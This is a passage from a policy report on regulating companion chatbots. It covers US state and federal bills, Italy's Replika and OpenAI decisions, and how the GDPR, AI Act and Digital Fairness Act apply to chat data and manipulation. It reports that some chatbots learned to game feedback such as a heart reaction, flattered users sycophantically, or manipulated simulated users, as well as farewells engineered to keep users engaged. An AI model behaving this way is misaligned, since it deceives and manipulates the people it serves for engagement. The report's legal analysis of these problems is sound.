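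Companies complain that many of the terms are vague. JCOTS gives "reasonable efforts" as an example and warns that most states have no technical agency to clarify such language. The complaint about vagueness is fair for a ban on "excessive" praise, because a chatbot writes millions of replies and no company can check each one by hand. It is less persuasive for rules about notifications, session length or memory, which a company can check in its settings.

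The free-speech objection, which OpenAI could also raise against the state lawsuits, is likewise weaker against limits on data or notifications than against bans on what a chatbot may write. The Assembly committee's staff doubt that it succeeds even against such bans, quoting the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped". They also cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's choices become less connected to a person's. But they acknowledge the argument that a model carefully built to express its makers' views may convey protected speech. If a court strikes down one provision, clauses in the California and Washington laws keep the rest in force, but Oregon's law has no such clause.

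Strict rules could also take away support that people value. The committee's analysis cites research in which users described companions as comforting, non-judgemental and always available. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he thought it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. Adam's Law addresses this concern by letting parents relax the limits. This option is little help to a teenager who cannot confide in a parent, but the law allows chatbots to provide information about abuse and neglect. In a crisis, an operator can connect a child directly to a helpline instead of notifying a parent.

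Age checks create a privacy problem because a company may have to collect more data about everyone to identify children. California's main answer, which works for apps, is a signal from the user's device that contains only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Operators of chatbots used through a web browser will have to follow rules the attorney general has yet to finalise, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The draft rules permit facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. The privacy problem is therefore worse for websites, unless companies adopt the cryptographic methods.

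A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network objected to the costs for startups. In response, the legislature replaced annual audits with audits every two years and added the temporary exemption for smaller companies.

There has been little enforcement so far. When JCOTS listed the main government suits and investigations involving chatbots in August 2026, it did not identify any as based on SB 243, which had been in force for only eight months. Pennsylvania, for example, sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine over a character that claimed to be a doctor of psychiatry, and other states have relied on older consumer law. The first reports under SB 243 are not due until 2027.

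### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Congress had not passed a law on companion chatbots when JCOTS reported in August 2026. Four bills show how differently its members approach the subject:

| Bill | Main effect on chatbots | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans minors from AI companions and requires age verification | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act | Bans adverts implying that a chatbot has a professional licence | Introduced |
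| SAFE BOTs Act | Requires disclosures to minors and a break reminder after three hours; overrides state laws on the same matters | Introduced |
| KIDS Act | Requires disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders for minors; bans the use of minors' data for targeted adverts | Passed by the House |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

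In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order that opposed burdensome state AI laws but made an exception for "child safety protections", which JCOTS gives as one reason several states concentrated on minors. The order cannot overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The AI news site Intelligibberish (2026) reported in April that the Justice Department's task force for challenging state AI laws had not yet sued a state.

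The SAFE BOTs Act could pre-empt, or override, some state laws on companion apps. Its three-hour reminder would probably displace Washington's hourly notice to minors. The Act doesn't ban guilt-inducing farewells or prompts to return, so courts would have to decide whether state bans on them concern the "same matters" as the Act. If courts decided that they do, the Act would remove those protections without replacing them.

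## Italy's Replika decision and the European rules

American legislators have mostly limited what companies may do with children's data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also protects adults and covers every use of personal data, including training AI models. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has enforced the GDPR against Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The Garante blocked Luka from using Italians' data in 2023 and fined it €5 million in 2025. It left to a separate inquiry whether Luka could lawfully train its model on users' chats and reactions.

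### The block and the fine

Replika lets people create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Its developer, Luka, advertised it as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. Early in 2023, journalists who tested the app reported that it gave unsuitable replies to children, and the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

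Garante privacy issued its urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), partly because Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were children. Luka could not rely on a contract to justify using children's data, because children in Italy cannot legally make such a contract. The Garante also found that features meant to act on a person's mood could increase the risk to vulnerable people.

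Luka shut Italians out of the app. In June 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante, agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions, most of them about age checks and users' rights. One condition was a plan to let users flag inappropriate replies and give feedback on a session. This feedback can make a chatbot safer if the company uses it to remove bad replies.

The final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), judged Luka's practices on the day of the block and also recorded what was still wrong two years later.

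| Subject | Findings for 2 February 2023 | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The privacy policy did not match each use of data to a legal reason and gave none for developing the model | The policy gave a reason for each use |
| Transparency | The policy was only in English, gave no storage periods, did not make clear that the app was for adults and could mislead users about transfers to the US | Still only in English, with no storage periods and a potentially misleading account of transfers |
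| Age checks | None | Users could change their date of birth after signing up, or get round a 24-hour lockout with private browsing |

Luka did not answer the formal charges. The Garante dropped one of them, about children's consent, because Luka did not offer the app to children. It gave the company 30 days to fix the remaining faults. The published decision omits the size of the fine, but the press release, Garante privacy's *AI*, gives it as €5 million.

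None of these breaches concerns Replika's effect on anyone's beliefs. The Garante thought foreign media reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot supported its concerns about children, but it did not decide whether Replika had caused any harm.

### What Luka disclosed about training

The decision is more revealing about how Luka used its data. In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that it used chats for two purposes. One was to reply to the user. The other, "Model Development", meant fine-tuning the language model with three kinds of data:

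- reactions to a reply, which could be "like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive"
- ratings of a conversation as happy, neutral or sad
- snippets of chat that gave the reactions and ratings some context

Luka admitted that it used feedback showing users' approval to develop its companion chatbot. It said that it used the data to evaluate the model, find patterns and build filters against inappropriate content. The admission does not show that Luka rewarded the model for keeping people talking, but the "love" reaction is much like the heart reaction that Meta's chatbot learned to exploit.

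Luka also said that it used no personal data for Model Development, because it removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. Yet it named a legal basis for Model Development, which it would need only if it processed personal data. Both statements could be true if the legal basis covered anonymizing the chats.

Removing names may not make a chat anonymous. Suppose a snippet mentions an illness that affects one person in 1,000, a job held by one in 500 and a province where one Italian in 50 lives. If these facts are independent, about 2.4 of Italy's 59 million people fit all three (59,000,000 / (1,000 × 500 × 50)). A neighbour could probably work out which of them wrote it.

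The Garante did not settle this point. When it announced the fine, it opened the separate inquiry and asked Luka how it had assessed the risks of training, what kinds of personal data it had used and whether it had anonymised the data. That inquiry matters more than the fine for understanding how chats shape a chatbot, but the Garante's documents on the case contain no result from it.

### The appeal and the OpenAI precedent

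Luka appears to have appealed. According to a note on the decision, the Garante will not apply the extra penalty of publishing the order while a challenge is pending. In a parallel case about ChatGPT, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) explained that filing an appeal automatically suspends this penalty.

In that parallel case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Rome court upheld OpenAI's appeal in March 2026, according to the notice that now replaces the decision online, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court annulled the fine on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

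A company with its main EU office in one member country answers chiefly to that country's data protection authority. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, after the Italian investigation had begun. Luka told the Garante that it also had an EU establishment, in the Netherlands, but it gave no company name, address or documents, and the Garante rejected the claim. The OpenAI ruling will therefore probably help Luka only if Luka can prove that the Dutch office existed.

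### How the GDPR applies to chats

A company needs one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. Three of them matter most for chatbots:

- Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and the user must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.
- A contract justifies only what is necessary to provide the service the user asked for. The EU's Court of Justice read this strictly in a 2023 case against Meta and doubted that a social network needs personalised adverts in order to work.
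- Legitimate interests require a three-step test. The company must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that users' interests and rights do not outweigh its own.

Luka relied on contract as its legal basis for processing conversations and on legitimate interests for model development. The Garante criticised Luka's risk assessment for naming legitimate interests without working through the three steps required to justify relying on them. The assessment was also undated, so Luka could not use it to show that it had chosen a legal basis before the block.

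Under the purpose limitation rule, a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on its link to the original one, how sensitive the data is, what users would expect and how the reuse could affect those users.

The European rules give extra protection to some data, including data about health, sex life, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs. A company may use such data only under a short list of exceptions, which does not include contract or legitimate interests. For a commercial chatbot, the realistic exception is explicit consent. Luka argued that people who volunteer such details in a chat have given that consent. The argument is weak because someone who tells Replika about their depression wants a reply and has not expressly agreed to anything else. The 2023 order cited the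 rule on sensitive data, but the 2025 decision made no finding about it.

The protection for beliefs also covers only religious and philosophical ones, so Ruth's suspicion of her neighbour gets no special protection as a belief. But if the service inferred that she might be paranoid, that inference would be health data, because the Court of Justice has held that information counts as sensitive even when it reveals a protected fact indirectly.

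Such an inference would also be profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate someone's health, interests, behaviour or other personal traits. Profiling is lawful if it has a legal basis. Stricter rules apply only when a fully automated decision, such as refusing a loan, has legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing the tone of a reply would rarely have such effects. Luka told the Garante that it did no profiling.

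Users can object to any processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the processing is for direct marketing, the company must always stop. An objection works best before training, because a company cannot easily remove one person's chats from a trained model.

### The five uses under the GDPR

Suppose Ruth lives in Milan. The rules treat the five uses of her data very differently.

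A company can probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on ordinary chats if it explains the training clearly and lets people refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can use this basis if they pass the three-step test. The second step, necessity, could be hard to meet for thumbs-ups, because a company that can train on paid reviewers' ratings has to explain why it also needs ratings from users like Ruth. Training on chats about health requires explicit consent, and a company that trains on millions of conversations will find it hard to separate these chats from the rest.

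An A/B test is the easiest use of conversation data to justify under the GDPR, because it needs little more than a record of who returned, which is much less sensitive than the chats, and the result is a statistic about a large group. The GDPR therefore does little to stop a company from releasing the more flattering of two models because more people came back to it.

If Ruth has asked for a chatbot that remembers her, the company can rely on its contract with her as the legal basis for storing memories. It would need her explicit consent to store notes about her health. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The note "upstairs neighbour is recording her" fails that test, and it is about the neighbour as well as Ruth. An accurate note would read "Ruth suspects that her neighbour is recording her". The accuracy requirement suits this problem unusually well because the memory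 systems that Bensal and colleagues tested tended to leave out corrections. However, its drafters did not have chatbots in mind, and the neighbour is unlikely ever to learn that the note exists.

Companies will usually need users' consent to base adverts on past chats, in light of the 2023 ruling against Meta. The European exceptions in Meta's and OpenAI's advertising policies are consistent with this.

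The GDPR has no special rule that lets a bankrupt company sell chats. A buyer would need its own legal basis, have to tell users who now held their data, and be bound by the purpose for which the first company collected it. Continuing to run the same app would probably be compatible with that purpose, but using personal disclosures in old chats to target adverts probably would not.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

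The GDPR governs the data a chatbot uses, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also governs some of its output. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned a few practices. A company that breaks these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation has four elements:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
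2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even without a manipulative technique, provided the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

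The European Commission published guidelines on both bans in February 2025, though they do not bind the courts. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm towards the level the bans require. It weighs how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are and whether small effects build up. A companion app that keeps someone talking for another minute after they say goodbye would fall well short of that level, but it might reach it by doing so every night to a user who was losing sleep and had begun to miss work.

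Engagement training is a harder case because usually nobody sets out to manipulate. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, and the second element refers to an "objective" or an "effect", although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude accidents. The Commission's guidelines go further and accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody wanted, for example by gaming reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users in much this way.

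An unintended effect could therefore fall under the ban. The preamble protects companies from liability for outside factors that they could not reasonably foresee or control. Now that researchers have published such results, a developer would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the effect, and hardest if its own testers had objected to the model.

The April 2025 ChatGPT update shows how much a regulator would have to prove under the EU's ban on manipulative AI techniques. The ban already applied, although regulators could not impose fines until that August. Some OpenAI staff had warned about the model, which would help show that harm was foreseeable. But the regulator would have to establish that the model's flattery was a manipulative technique rather than just a bad tone. It would also have to find people who made a harmful decision because of the flattery in the few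 days before OpenAI withdrew the update.

The third element is especially hard to meet in cases about beliefs, because a belief is not a decision. The ban does not apply if the chatbot only makes Ruth more certain about her neighbour, but it might if she gives up her flat because of what the chatbot wrote and would otherwise have stayed.

Under the guidelines, the ban on exploiting vulnerability does not treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it could still break the ban on manipulation. Serious debt can count, so an AI system that learned to show expensive loans to people in financial trouble would be easier to challenge under this ban than a companion that learned to act clingy with lonely people. Some users with psychosis would probably qualify as disabled under the ban, but the app might have no record of their illness.

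### Where the Digital Services Act reaches

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that store or spread other people's content. Its rules for online platforms cover services that distribute users' posts to the public, so they do not clearly apply to a reply that ChatGPT writes privately to Ruth. They probably apply to the part of a companion app where users publish characters for others to talk to.

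The DSA affects chats more directly when a company uses them on a social network. A platform may not use sensitive data to profile people for targeted adverts, even if they consent, and may not profile children for targeted adverts at all. If Meta extended its chat-based adverts to the EU, both bans would apply on Facebook and Instagram.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it as a search engine under these rules. But designation would not automatically extend the rules to every private conversation, and a delusional spiral may never involve a web search.

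### Proposals in late 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations and notes that neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents member states, has yet taken a position.

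The proposal would ban "dark patterns", designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. A companion law would allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for cross-border abuses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants people to be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. That article lists social media, video platforms, shops, streaming, booking sites and games among the services covered. It does not list chatbots, but they are probably covered too, since the current directive applies to any business that deals with consumers.

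The Commission had proposed a separate law to protect children online, the KIDS Act, in September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative part. The concept suits feeds better than chatbots. An app can let users turn off endless scrolling, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with users is spread through the model's weights, and few people would think to look for a setting that turns it off.

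The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. The figure includes the value of lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. If lost time counts as harm, even small delays matter. The most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept users for an extra 82 seconds, which would add up to more than eight hours a year if it worked every night.

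Other changes could make training easier to justify. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, unless users' interests outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the company had tried to keep them out. Users would get an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than their current right. Luka could then defend its legal basis for Model Development more easily, but any Replika user could refuse without giving a reason.

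### Whether the existing rules are enough

Those who think the existing rules suffice can point to the overlap between them. The GDPR covers the data, the AI Act covers the worst manipulation, and consumer law covers much of what falls between the two. In 2021 the Commission advised that the unfair-practices directive can apply to the decision to keep using a service, which would include staying after a chatbot hints that it has more to say.

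Regulators have also gotten companies to change their products without winning a lasting fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits Italy's temporary 2023 ban on ChatGPT with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, after which Meta resumed with better notices and easier ways to object. Luka also rewrote its policy and added age checks before it was fined.

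The same article argues that formal enforcement is nearly absent, and describes the annulled OpenAI fine as the only final GDPR decision about the period when generative AI reached the public. That description leaves out the fine against Luka, but the Replika case hardly weakens the argument. The Garante issued the fine 26 months after the block, enough time for developers to replace a chatbot's model several times, and its findings describe the app as it was on one day in 2023.

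Faster enforcement would not address every case. The GDPR would not stop a chatbot that had learned to flatter only from paid reviewers, and Article 5 of the AI Act would prohibit it only if it led to a harmful decision. A good deal of ordinary sycophancy therefore strengthens an adult's false belief without breaking either law. The Digital Fairness Act is the most likely place for a rule about it.

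The current proposal may not provide one. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also sees real advances but questions the proposal's scope and coherence. The concern about responsibility applies to chatbots too, because a setting that makes them less agreeable, like an opt-in coaching mode, depends on users to turn it on. A rule could instead require companies to test for sycophancy before release and keep the results, so that regulators would not have to depend on users to notice the problem.
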